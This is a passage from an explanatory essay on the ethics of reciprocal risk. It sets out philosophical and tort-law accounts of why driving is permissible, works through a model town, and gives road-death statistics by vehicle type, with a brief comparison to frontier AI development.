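# Road traffic as the standard example of reciprocal risk, and how far frontier AI development resembles it

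## What is a reciprocal risk, and why is driving the usual example?

A reciprocal risk is one that people impose on one another in roughly the same kind and degree. Moral philosophers and legal theorists use the idea to explain why it can be permissible to do something that might kill a stranger, and their usual example is driving.

A woman drives across town to buy paint. On the way she passes other drivers, a cyclist, two children on the pavement and a man reading in a house close to the road. She very slightly raises each person's chance of dying that day. None of them agreed to this, and she could hardly have asked them, because she did not know whom she would pass. She probably comes home having hurt nobody, but her trip is still an example of risk imposition, which means an action that raises someone else's chance of suffering harm.

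Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, uses a case of Russian roulette to argue that imposing a risk can wrong someone even if no injury follows. One man spins the cylinder, aims at another who is asleep, and pulls the trigger on an empty chamber. The sleeper never finds out. A bystander could still rightly have used force to stop the game, the state could punish the player, and no amount of enjoyment would justify playing. Smith takes these as signs that the sleeper had a right against the risk itself.

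Theorists disagree about why. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, sets out the two main positions. Claire Finkelstein counts the risk itself as a harm. Stephen Perry disagrees, arguing that talk of risk only reflects our ignorance of who will get hurt, but he still thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a right. On either view, drivers must justify the risk they impose on others, even if no one is hurt.

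### Why nobody can have a veto

If everyone had an absolute right against risk, Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, a resident's right not to be killed by a driver would include a right that he do nothing with any chance of killing her. He could not drive in her town, or do much else. Even making toast would be forbidden, since in an example of Smith's it carries a chance, in the order of one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour.

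If people could waive the right, driving would be permissible once everyone it endangers had agreed, but requiring actual consent would give each resident a veto over every driver in town. Drivers could likewise veto activities that endanger them. In Hansson's example, one person can stop another from heating a house with coal, because the smoke adds to the health risks of everyone nearby. The result is what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". This can happen without anyone being unreasonable or spiteful, since each person only has to insist on what the rule grants.

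Some philosophers replace actual consent with the consent that people would give in an imagined fair choice. This removes the veto, but it is unclear what the imagined people would agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts two answers. John Rawls held that people who did not know their place in society would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi held that they would maximise expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The two rules can lead to different conclusions about the same risk. As Hansson points out, if all the imagined people use the same rule, that rule determines which risks are acceptable and the contract adds little.

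### How slight a chance?

It seems natural to think that rights protect people only against risks above a certain size. Nozick (1974) raised the difficulty with this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asking how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate a right.

Nozick considered a limit on expected harm. An action would violate a right if p × H reached some fixed value v, where p is the probability of a harm and H measures how bad it is. The natural choice for v is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen. In the natural-rights tradition Nozick was writing about, even stealing a penny or a pin violates a right, so v would be very small.

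McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, imagines a Sunday drive, purely for pleasure, that puts a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. If a risk violates someone's rights when the harm, weighted by its probability, is at least as bad as losing some amount v, then the verdict on the drive depends on v. With v set at one penny, a one-in-a-million risk violates Jones's rights whenever the harm is at least as bad as losing a million pennies, or $10,000. Death is worse than that, so the drive violates Jones's rights. A v high enough to permit the drive would also permit a good deal of petty theft.

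A limit on probability alone does no better. Smith supposes a limit of one in 500,000 and a man who picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet. If each revolver has six chambers, the risk to the person he fires at is one in 600,000. That is below the limit, but he still may not do this to someone for fun.

The other problem arises when a risk is spread over many people. In a case that Smith takes from McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of being poisoned, or in a river with a million people downstream, who each face a one-in-a-million risk. If the limit lies between those two figures, he violates a right by using the pond but not by using the river. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river poisons at least one person is 1 − (1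 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent (Smith gives 64).

Traffic is a lot like the river. Each trip adds almost nothing to anyone's danger, but together the trips kill people every day. Nozick saw that many acts, each too safe to frighten anyone, can add up to a danger worth fearing, with no single person responsible for it. Banning all such acts would be needlessly strict, but it is hard to say which ones to ban.

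McCarthy's own solution is to keep the right against every risk, however small, but deny that it is absolute. People may infringe it when the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person at risk. A modest benefit, such as a pleasant drive, can therefore justify a tiny risk, while speeding needs a stronger reason, such as getting an injured passenger to hospital. This fits most ordinary judgements about the road. It has trouble with the case of a man who plays Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun and enjoys it exactly as much as the driver enjoys the drive. The risk and the benefit are the same, but hardly anyone thinks the two acts are alike.

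McCarthy suggests that intention makes the difference, since the roulette player means to endanger Jones and the driver does not. Smith replies with a good counterexample, in which a man with a broken toaster is offered a slice of toast if he will play the low-risk game on a neighbour. The man wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anybody, but his act is hardly better for that.

In a footnote, Nozick suspected that it was a mistake to start with a continuous scale of probabilities and look for a line on it, because any line except those at zero and one will be arbitrary. A theory might do better by starting from considerations "perpendicular" to probability, though Nozick thought that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of this sort. Reciprocity is a candidate because it depends on the relationship between the person who creates a risk and the person who bears it.

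### The exemption problem

Hansson recasts the question in terms of rights. On this view, each person has a prima facie right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The exemption problem is to determine when it is overridden. Hansson adds that the right still exists even when it is overridden. The driver may therefore still owe something to the people she endangers.

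According to Hansson, the dominant approach in professional risk analysis is to accept a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, with each bad outcome weighted by its probability. On this view, driving is permissible because the benefits of fast, flexible travel, summed over everyone, outweigh the deaths and injuries it causes.

The weakness of the approach is that it takes no account of who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone must expose either one person to a 0.9 chance of death or a hundred people to a 0.01 chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a rule that minimises the total would expose one person to nearly certain death to reduce expected deaths by 0.1. Hansson's more everyday case is a polluting factory in Sweden. The country gains more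 than it loses, but the people who live beside the plant bear all the harm to health and receive only a small part of the gain.

The rival kind of answer holds that a risk must be justified for each person exposed to it, even if it is worth taking on the whole. Hansson proposes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Hansson calls the proposal preliminary, and much depends on what "equitable" means. Still, it addresses why a particular person may be made to bear a risk, which a sum of benefits leaves out. It also makes exchange relevant, since a person whom others may endanger by driving may endanger them in the same way.

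### Two aircraft and the people below

The legal theorist George Fletcher had already defined such an exchange for tort law, the part of the law that decides who pays when one person injures another. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, gives the example of two aircraft flying in the same area. Each could collide with the other, so each imposes on the other about as much risk as it bears, which makes the risk reciprocal. Either plane could also fall on the people in the houses below, who impose no comparable risk in return, so the risk to them is nonreciprocal.

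Reciprocal risks can be grave or slight. Fletcher notes that motorists impose grave risks on each other and ballplayers slight ones, and he counts both as reciprocal. Whether a risk is reciprocal also depends on what the neighbours are doing, not just on the act that creates it. Fletcher discusses the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a new reservoir broke into an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. He treats that risk as nonreciprocal because the mine posed no such threat to the reservoir. In textile country, with mills, dams and reservoirs all around, the same reservoir would have added one more risk of a kind the neighbours already imposed on each other.

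A risk is reciprocal in Fletcher's sense only if each party poses a comparable danger to the other. This is easy to confuse with a looser sense in which nearly every accident has two sides. Steigleder mentions a point that Perry drew from the economist Ronald Coase, that the person at risk also helps to cause the risk by being in a certain place at a certain time. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb does help to bring about a collision, but she poses far less danger to the driver than the driver poses to her.

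Fletcher was also asking a different question from Hansson's, namely who should bear the loss after an accident. In his scheme, a nonreciprocal risk could be lawful. Airlines, for example, may fly over houses, but they must pay for damage on the ground even if they were careful, whereas a pilot who hits another plane pays only if someone can show negligence. Using Fletcher's distinction to explain why people may drive at all therefore requires a further argument that it also bears on which risks people may impose.

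### Why driving became the example

Driving is unusual in being both an everyday habit and a serious danger to life. Few people fly planes or build reservoirs, and common activities such as making toast almost never kill other people. Road crashes kill more than 1.2 million people a year, according to *Why Not Road Ethics?* (2020). Many of the people whom drivers endanger also drive, so the risk seems at first sight to be reciprocal, as it is between Fletcher's two aircraft.

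Hardly anybody thinks driving is wrong. Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, discuss what might change this view, but they begin by noting how firmly it is held. Most philosophers, they say, would consider a theory of risk refuted if it forbade driving. They also point out that drunk driving is a stock example of a risk that nobody may impose, so a theory has to permit sober driving and condemn drunk driving.

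This makes driving a convenient test for theories, though philosophers have spent much less effort examining driving itself. *Why Not Road Ethics?* complains that professional ethicists have almost entirely ignored the subject. Bhargava and Berkey assume for the sake of argument that ordinary driving is permissible today, but allow that there may be plausible grounds for doubt. They argue that ordinary driving will become impermissible once self-driving cars are safer for other people and equally available, affordable and useful. If they are right, whether driving is permissible depends partly on whether there is a safer way to get about, so reciprocity alone cannot fully explain why it is permissible.

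Fletcher notes that we can explain why two careful drivers who collide owe each other nothing by saying either that the risks were reciprocal or that ordinary driving benefits society. Both explanations give the same result in the standard example, so telling them apart requires cases where people bear the risk of traffic without imposing it.

Frontier AI development, meaning the training, testing and release of the most capable general AI models, also raises the exemption problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns of major risks from these systems that are hard to anticipate fully or constrain in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists, as an unsolved question, how to define risk acceptance criteria that are meaningfully tied to harms. The comparison with traffic asks whether AI developers and the public impose risks on each other, as two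 drivers do, or whether developers impose risks on the public in the way an aircraft does on the houses below.

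## How does the argument from reciprocity justify driving?

In its simplest form, the argument from reciprocity describes a trade between two people. If A may drive and so expose B to some danger, then B may drive and expose A to the corresponding danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this exchange as part of a solution to the exemption problem. Each person gives up a little safety in return for the use of a car, and most people seem to think the trade is worth it.

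This brief version of the trade leaves open how closely the two dangers must match, and whether they must match between every two people in a town or only for each person overall. It also assumes that the car is worth the danger. Fletcher, the legal theorist Charles Fried and Hansson each worked out a fuller version, and they differ on these points.

### Equal security

Fletcher starts from the claim that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk. He models this on Rawls's principle that each person has a right to the most extensive liberty compatible with a like liberty for everyone else, but replaces liberty with security.

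People who are equally secure still face some risk from one another. Most households include pets, children or friends who might hurt a neighbour or break something of his. Fletcher treats these dangers as background risks, which people have to put up with as part of living in a group. Since nearly everyone creates them, they cancel out, and a person harmed by one has no claim to compensation. But someone who brings an unruly horse into the city adds a danger that his neighbours do not create in return, so he must pay for any harm the horse does.

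Among drivers, ordinary driving is a background risk too. "If we all drive," Fletcher writes, "we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving." The condition that we all drive is important because he later counts motoring among the activities that impose nonreciprocal risks on people nearby, including pedestrians.

On Fletcher's account, a driver who breaks her leg in a collision that was nobody's fault is owed nothing because she has waived part of her right to security. This "strategy of waiver", as he calls it, depends on what the victim was doing. She had chosen an activity more dangerous than staying at home, and she was endangering other drivers as much as they endangered her. A court may treat that choice as giving up some security for the freedom to drive. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, explains the moral idea that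 a person who is as likely to injure the other party as to be injured by them cannot complain when she is the one hurt.

This waiver is odd because the driver never told anyone she was giving something up, and it may not have crossed her mind. Fletcher infers it from her conduct. The idea seems closer to fairness than to consent, since she cannot insist that other drivers keep her safer than she keeps them. It has a clear advantage over actual consent because no driver gets a veto over the rest.

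Fletcher also doubts that careful drivers would gain anything by compensating each other. Under strict liability, a driver pays for the injuries she causes even if she took reasonable care. Between drivers, this rule would only replace the risk of suffering a loss with the risk of having to pay for someone else's. Hurd similarly argues that people whose risks really are reciprocal should, over time, cause about as much harm as they suffer, so shifting losses between them costs money and leaves each person roughly where they began. This argument is more convincing for minor damage than for deaths, because fatal crashes can't even out over a person's lifetime.

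### From compensation to permission

So far, Fletcher's theory addresses only who pays for harm. It does not forbid even grossly unequal risks, so it cannot yet explain why driving is permissible.

The principle is still useful for moral questions. Hurd observes that, by its logic, unequal risk is itself unfair, even before anyone gets hurt. She means this as an objection, one of several that lead her to reject the theory, because courts award damages only for harm. But it helps with the moral question because the principle then applies even to a driver who gets home without hitting anybody. If that driver and the others endanger one another equally, they remain equally secure, and the others can't complain that she has taken an unfair share.

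Equal security is not enough to justify driving, because a town that banned cars would also give everyone equal security, and more of it. Fletcher's principle gives each person a right to the *maximum* security compatible with a like security for everyone else, so, taken literally, it favours the ban. One could reply that people want to drive, but Fletcher is reluctant to let benefits decide the matter. Looking back on the article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) described his theory as resting on Kantian principles, with courts considering only the rights of the parties and not the social consequences. The waiver implicitly brings some of the benefits back into the argument, since a driver gives up security for something she values more.

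Keating (2000) argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* that each person has an interest in liberty, as someone who might injure others, and an interest in security, as someone whom others might injure. When risks are equal in probability and gravity, everyone gives up the same amount of security and gains the same amount of liberty. This exchange could still leave everyone worse off, so Keating also requires that each person's gain in liberty exceed her loss of security.

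### Why careless driving breaks the terms

The exchange covers only ordinary driving. A woman who reads her messages at the wheel imposes more danger on careful drivers than they impose on her. Fletcher understands negligence as this kind of excess, a risk that "unduly exceeds the bounds of reciprocity". Careful drivers have waived their claim to be safe from driving like their own, but they have not accepted the added danger of her carelessness. If two careless drivers collide, the traditional rule of contributory negligence denies the injured one any damages. Fletcher can explain this rule too, because the injured driver's own carelessness makes the risks reciprocal again.

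To see whether risks balance, one has to compare them within some group, called the community of risk. Fletcher uses different communities for different activities. Keeping a dog is reciprocal within the community as a whole, while driving is reciprocal within the narrower community of people who drive normally. He allows that careless driving might even be reciprocal among careless drivers.

Letting people choose the community is a problem, because they can then make almost any risk count as reciprocal, even that of two men racing each other through the streets at night. The community of normal drivers isn't fixed either, since what is normal depends on what people do. Hurd mentions speeding on California freeways and using a phone at the wheel. Both may be common enough to count as reciprocal, even if their benefits do not justify the danger. If a whole town drives badly, bad driving is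 the background risk, so Fletcher's standard can be used to identify someone who drives worse than everyone else, but not to show that everyone else drives safely enough.

Fletcher also saw a difficulty in deciding what counts as the same kind of risk. The risk from one neighbour's dog presumably offsets the risk from another's cat, but it is much less clear that playing baseball in the street offsets hunting quail in the woods behind the house. He thought this was a matter of judgement, and that lawyers would find such judgements uncomfortably imprecise. This problem does not arise between two people who drive similar cars, which may partly explain why traffic is such a tidy example.

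### Fried's risk pool

Fletcher has more trouble with timing, even between drivers. He imagines a motorist who runs down a pedestrian who is walking to his own parked car. A minute later the victim would have been driving too, but at the moment of the accident he was endangering nobody. Fletcher says elsewhere in the article that a victim's right to compensation depends on what he was doing when he was injured, which suggests that this risk was nonreciprocal. Yet it seems strange that this right should depend on whether he had reached his car. Fletcher leaves the question open in a footnote and refers to Fried for another approach.

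In *An Anatomy of Values*, Fried (1970) treats permitted risk as a common pool from which each person may draw a fair share. As Fletcher describes the theory, risks imposed at different times then offset one another. For example, a man hit by a motorist while walking to his car drove yesterday and was about to drive again, so he has been drawing on the same pool as the motorist.

Suppose Ann and Bo are neighbours, and whichever of them is driving imposes a 1 in 10 million chance of death on the other each year. Ann drives for twenty-five years and then gives up her car. Bo walks until then and drives for the next twenty-five years. Only one of them endangers the other in any given year, but over the fifty years each imposes a total risk of about 2.5 in a million on the other, so they are even by the standard of the pool.

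With the pool, people also do not have to match their neighbours trip by trip. Someone who drives all summer and leaves the car in the garage all winter may draw as much from the pool as someone who drives a little every week.

Bo bears his share of the risk first, and he might die of something else before his turn to drive. This raises the question of how long a person may wait for the risks to balance. Keating thinks the wait should be short. On his account, the right to impose risks compensates a victim "in kind" only if she and her injurer belong to the same community of risk and she stands to inflict a similar injury on another member before long.

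A defender of the pool can reply that the arrangement only has to be fair before anyone knows who its victims will be. Keating himself argues that we must judge a practice of imposing risks at that point, when people set it up. Someone who knew she would die as a result might well reject even a practice that was good for people in her position. This reply helps justify the pool to a person who dies in a crash, because she had the same prospects as everyone else, but it does less to justify the pool to Bo, whose prospects were slightly worse than Ann's from the start.

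Dividing risk fairly also doesn't settle how much risk there should be. People could have equal shares of a total risk so large that all of them would be better off without it.

### Hansson's five rules

Hansson arrives at reciprocity by trial and error, in five attempts. He starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk and proposes a rule for when other people may override it. Each time, he looks for a case where the rule fails and then amends it.

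Hansson's first rule allows a risk whenever a greater benefit outweighs it, no matter who gets the benefit. Cars are useful enough for this rule to permit driving, but it also permits sacrificing one person for others. In his example, the managers of a leaking chemical factory could send a repairman to almost certain death, because letting the gas out would be expected to kill ten people nearby.

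So Hansson tries the other extreme, a rule that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless it brings *her* a greater benefit. This protects the repairman but also stops all traffic. Strangers who drive in Stockholm might hit Hansson or make him ill with their exhaust fumes, and he gains nothing from their being allowed to drive, nor do they gain from his driving. Under this rule, he and the other drivers could keep each other off the road, and they could also stop almost every other technology.

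The third rule introduces reciprocity. It also allows a risk if the risk belongs to a system in which several people face the same risk, and if the person exposed gains more from the system than she loses from the risk. Hansson still gains nothing from a stranger's trip across Stockholm, but he benefits from the arrangement that allows both strangers and him to drive. The rule therefore justifies a practice, and it justifies a particular trip only as part of that practice. McCarthy's Sunday driver, for example, puts Jones at a tiny risk for the sake of a pleasant afternoon. Under this rule, nobody has to weigh that one afternoon against the danger to Jones. It is enough that Jones may go for Sunday drives too, and that he is better off with both this freedom and the traffic than with neither.

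Under this rule, people exchange permission. Fletcher compares the dangers two people actually create, whereas Hansson compares what each of them may do. A man who has a licence but hardly ever drives endangers almost nobody, so on Fletcher's version he has waived very little. On Hansson's version he has received his benefit from the exchange, if being free to drive is worth enough to him.

The third rule lets people exchange only risks of the same kind, or, in Hansson's phrase, apples for apples but not apples for pears. Suppose a factory emits a chemical that slightly endangers its neighbours. One of them, Maria, never uses the factory's product, but she uses the product of a distant factory that endangers its own neighbours with different chemicals. One of those neighbours uses the product of the factory near Maria. Each benefits from a risk that the other bears, but the two risks are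 different, so the third rule forbids an exchange that may be good for both.

Hansson's fourth rule permits it, because the rule only requires a risk to be part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it. This is a major departure from Fletcher's kind of reciprocity, since Maria runs no factory and need not endanger anybody. By the same reasoning, a woman who poses no danger to drivers might still benefit in return for the risk they impose on her, through ambulances, well-stocked shops, or some part of the economy that has nothing to do with roads.

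The fourth rule fails in a society with two classes of workers. Upper-class workers lead protected lives, while lower-class workers face large dangers at work and are only slightly better off than they would be outside society. The rule permits this system because even the lower-class workers gain something from it. The result depends heavily on the comparison, since almost any arrangement benefits a person if the alternative is living alone outside society.

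To address this, Hansson's fifth and last rule requires the system to be equitable as well as advantageous, so that each person gets a fair share of its benefits. Driving is justified under this rule if it belongs to a fair system of risks from which each person gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that such a system might have to include ways to remove or compensate for the social inequalities that disease and disability cause.

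The fifth rule is hard to apply to a single activity. If the whole system is unfair to someone, it is not obvious whether the town should change its traffic, its factories or its taxes.

### Three conditions and a town of 1,001 drivers

Let r_ij be the chance that i's driving kills j in a given year, where i and j are any two people in a town. The arguments above rely on three different conditions, which are easy to run together:

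- Pairwise balance: r_ij ≈ r_ji for every two people. Any two people endanger each other about equally.
- Group balance: Σ_j r_ij ≈ Σ_j r_ji for each person i. She imposes about as much risk on all the others together as she bears from them.
- Net advantage: B_i > D_i × Σ_j r_ji for each person i. Here B_i is what the practice of driving is worth to her in a year, and D_i is how bad her death would be for her, measured on the same scale. She gains more from the practice than she can expect to lose.

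Fletcher's two aircraft satisfy pairwise balance. His statement that each participant contributes as much to the community of risk as he suffers from the others describes group balance. Fried's pool is also a form of group balance, with risks added up over years as well as people. Hansson's third and fourth rules require net advantage, and his fifth requires it along with other things.

An invented town can satisfy all three. It has 1,001 residents, all of whom drive, and each imposes a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of death on each of the others, so any two residents impose equal risks on each other. Each driver bears a total risk from the 1,000 others of 1,000 × 1/10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000 a year, and imposes the same total on them. (Adding the chances overstates her risk slightly, by about one part in 20,000.) The town can expect about one death every ten years.

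Whether drivers benefit from this exchange depends on how much driving is worth to them. If a driver can expect to live another forty years, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing them shortens her expected life by 40/10,000 of a year, or about 35 hours. Spread over the year, that is just under six minutes a day. If driving saves her more time than this, she benefits overall, at least on a crude estimate that counts only time and leaves out injuries, the price of the car and crashes that involve nobody else. By this measure, a commuter who would otherwise spend an extra half-hour a day on the bus clearly benefits.

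The argument from reciprocity is strongest in this case. No driver can complain that anyone endangers her more than she endangers them, or that she would be better off if everybody stopped driving. Someone will still die in a crash every ten years or so. The fairness of the arrangement may not comfort the victim's family, but before the crash the victim had as much reason as anyone to want it.

Small changes to the town can make one condition fail while others still hold. Suppose every driver becomes a thousand times more dangerous, so that each imposes a 1 in 10,000 chance of death on each of the others. The risks still balance perfectly, both in pairs and across the group. But each person now has a nearly 1 in 10 chance of dying on the road every year, and the town would surely be better off without cars.

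If the risks between every two people in a group balance, the risks across the group balance too, but a group can balance even when its pairs do not. Suppose Carla drives past Dev's gate as he walks out to his car, Dev drives past Eva's gate as she walks out to hers, and Eva later drives past Carla's as she does the same. Each imposes the same small risk on one of the others, so all three bear as much risk as they impose, although no two of them endanger each other. If reciprocity must hold between each two people, Dev has a complaint against Carla, because he poses no danger to her, but he has none if reciprocity only requires that people put no more risk into a shared pool than they bear from it. The pool seems the better account of traffic, because most drivers who pass on the road are strangers who may never meet again, and it would be odd if the fairness of driving depended on the balance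 of risk between each two of them.

If one driver in the original town replaces his car with a lorry that is ten times as dangerous to each of the others, he imposes a total risk of 1 in 1,000 but still bears only 1 in 10,000, so neither kind of balance holds for him. Yet everyone else's yearly risk rises by less than 1 per cent, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.009 in 10,000. For someone with forty years left to live, each year of this added risk takes about nineteen minutes off their life expectancy. If the lorry stocks the shops, it is probably worth far more than that to everyone.

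Keating gives a real example of such a lopsided but useful risk, the transport of petrol by road, which can cause massive explosions. Most people never expect to send a tanker anywhere, so the right to do so is worth little to them, but they benefit from the petrol. He would permit the practice if the operators compensate the people they injure, even when the operators were careful. Fletcher's footnote contains a similar puzzle, in which an ambulance speeding to rescue an injured pedestrian injures another. The person it hits posed no comparable danger to it, but he belongs to a class of people whom ambulances rescue.

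A man could drive an ordinary car so carelessly that he, like the lorry driver, was ten times as dangerous to each of the others. Fletcher would make both men pay for the harm they do. Yet most people would let the lorry on the road and take away the careless man's licence. The risks are the same, so they cannot explain the difference. Unlike the careless driving, the lorry gives people something in return for the extra danger. An argument based only on the balance of risks therefore leaves out part of what makes driving permissible.

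The net advantage requirement also has a gap, because very unequal gains can satisfy it. A driver who saves ten minutes a day and a driver who saves two hours both exceed the six-minute threshold. Hansson's demand for a fair share is one response. Keating asks that people who impose equal risks do so for reasons that are equally good as well as sufficient. Neither offers a formula for applying its standard.

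Adding up all the risk on the road cannot show whether group balance holds. Every risk that one member of a closed group imposes on another is a risk that the other bears, so the total imposed always equals the total borne. The totals match in the town with the lorry, and they would also match in a town where one man drove a tank and everyone else walked. Group balance has to hold for each person separately, so testing it on real roads requires figures on who endangers whom.

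## How unequal are the risks on real roads?

In Great Britain in 2019, collisions with motor vehicles killed 517 pedestrians and cyclists, while collisions with pedestrians and cyclists killed three people in motor vehicles. *What kills most on the roads?* (Webster and Davies, 2020) takes both figures from police records. The figures rule out pairwise balance between a person in a car and a person on foot. Group balance is harder to judge, because the person on foot may also drive at other times.

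Road safety statistics mostly group deaths by how the victims were travelling. This shows who is vulnerable, but testing whether the risks are reciprocal also requires knowing each vehicle's external risk, the danger it poses to people outside it. Cyclists have a high death rate but kill hardly anyone else, while lorries protect their drivers very well but are deadly to other people.

### The worldwide toll

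Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). More than half of the dead were not in a car, and nearly a third were motorcyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists make up more than a quarter of road deaths, according to slightly older figures in the Daily Guardian's *WHO Pushes for Safer Walking, Cycling to Cut Road Deaths*.

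The 21 per cent in WHO's headline is the fall in the death *rate* since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9 per cent, according to the version of the release quoted in iRAP's *WHO new data*. Both figures can be right if the rate is per head, because the world's population grew by about a sixth over those years.

Road crashes are the leading cause of death among people aged 5 to 29, partly because other causes of death are rare at those ages. This doesn't mean that most victims are young; two thirds are between 18 and 59, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries*.

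The risk of road death is much higher in poorer countries than in rich ones. According to WHO's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026), 92 per cent of deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have around 60 per cent of the world's vehicles. High-income countries have about 40 per cent of the vehicles and 8 per cent of the deaths, so the poorer group has nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle. The gap is probably widening in places, since WHO reports a 36 per cent drop in deaths in its European region and a 17 per cent rise in its African region.

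These differences between countries are relevant to net advantage, because the same freedom to drive comes with a much larger chance of death in some countries than in others. They are not themselves evidence of nonreciprocal risk. A driver in Sweden doesn't endanger a pedestrian in Nigeria, so the two aren't in the same community of risk.

Roads don't always become safer in rich countries either. The United States is one of six countries where deaths of pedestrians and vehicle occupants rose between 1990 and 2023, according to a *Lancet Public Health* study covered by Fortune (2026). Worldwide, the rate of road deaths fell by more than 30 per cent over the same period. But American road deaths fell in both 2024 and 2025.

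Great Britain had the fourth-lowest road death rate per head of 36 countries in 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025). In 2025, crashes there killed 1,538 people, 4 per cent fewer than the year before, but the number killed or seriously injured rose by 4 per cent to 29,918, according to TRL (2026), a transport research company. The dead included 629 people in cars, 364 on foot and 79 on bicycles, and about a quarter were motorcyclists, according to the cycling news site road.cc.

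### Who kills whom

To compare the risk each group imposes with the risk it suffers, we need to know both how the victim was travelling and what other vehicle was in the crash. Webster and Davies classified every road death in Great Britain in 2019 this way, using the last year before the pandemic changed how people travelled. Each row in the table below is a group of victims, and each column is what they collided with. The table combines Webster and Davies's two classes of motorcycle.

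| Victim was using | Bicycle | Motorcycle | Car | Bus or coach | Van | Lorry | Other vehicle | Two or more other vehicles | No other vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicle (on foot) | 5 | 15 | 305 | 29 | 33 | 51 | 11 | 21 | 0 | 470 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 100 |
| Motorcycle | 0 | 5 | 119 | 4 | 20 | 19 | 8 | 84 | 77 | 336 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 227 | 11 | 28 | 75 | 12 | 144 | 237 | 736 |
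| Bus or coach | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Van | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 43 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Other vehicle | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 34 |
| Total | 7 | 21 | 721 | 46 | 93 | 178 | 40 | 278 | 368 | 1,752 |

In crashes where the only other vehicle was a car, 721 people died, of whom 227 were in cars themselves and 494 were not. Another 128 car occupants died in collisions with a single vehicle of some other type. As a group, people in cars therefore imposed almost four deaths on people outside cars for each death imposed on them by other types of vehicle.

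The same calculation gives 172 deaths imposed and 3 suffered for lorries, 16 imposed and 170 suffered for motorcycles, and 6 imposed and 73 suffered for bicycles.

A car driver's risk in a crash depends on the other vehicle. Crashes between a car and a bicycle killed 48 cyclists and one car occupant, while crashes between a car and a lorry killed 75 car occupants and three lorry occupants. A driver who endangers cyclists on a country road is in a fairly similar position to them on a road full of lorries.

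The two-car collision that philosophers usually have in mind accounted for 227 deaths, 13 per cent of all road deaths. Adding every car occupant killed in a crash with two or more other vehicles, some of which were not cars, raises the share to only 21 per cent. Some of the dead were passengers, including children, who were not imposing a risk on anybody.

Another 368 people died in crashes that involved no other vehicle. A driver who hits a tree mostly endangers himself and his passengers, so most of these deaths have little to do with the risks drivers impose on each other. They still matter to whether driving is worth it.

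The overall pattern is stable from year to year, although a single year's figures could be a fluke, especially in the cells with only a handful of deaths. In 2021, 48 per cent of the people killed by cars were walking or cycling and 30 per cent were in other cars, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2022). The shares in the 2019 table are 49 and 31 per cent. The department's pedestrian factsheet, *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), covers 1,906 pedestrian deaths from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 1,047 resulted from a collision with a single car and 9 from a collision with a single bicycle.

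None of this settles who was at fault. Webster and Davies stress that their figures don't imply blame. In fatal or serious collisions between pedestrians and vehicles, police officers recorded a failure to look properly for 67 per cent of the pedestrians and 50 per cent of the vehicles. The Department for Transport warns that these are quick, subjective judgements, and pedestrians who were killed can't give their account. But even if the officers were right every time, the risks would still be unequal, because the pedestrian is usually the one endangered, whichever of the two failed to look.

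### Lorries, vans and buses

The chance that a collision kills depends heavily on the vehicle. Among pedestrians whom the police recorded as hurt between 2020 and 2024, 0.4 per cent of those hit by a bicycle died, compared with 1.6 per cent of those hit by a car, 2.6 per cent by a van, 3.4 per cent by a bus or coach, and 16.4 per cent by a lorry.

The pattern is similar for cyclists. According to the Department for Transport's companion factsheet on cycling, *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), 0.4 per cent of cyclists hurt in a collision with a car died, compared with 5.8 per cent of those hurt in a collision with a lorry.

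Weight can't be the whole explanation, because lorries and bicycles use different roads at different speeds, and people often don't report minor injuries to the police. But underreporting can't easily explain a tenfold difference between lorries and cars. The official categories are also broad. A small hatchback and a large SUV both count as a car, so the table doesn't show any difference in the danger they pose to other people.

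France shows the same imbalance. *L'accidentalité routière en France* (Guénivet, Janes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,263 people died on the roads of metropolitan France in 2025. Of these, 783 died in crashes involving a van, lorry, bus or coach, but only 160 of the 783 were in one of those vehicles.

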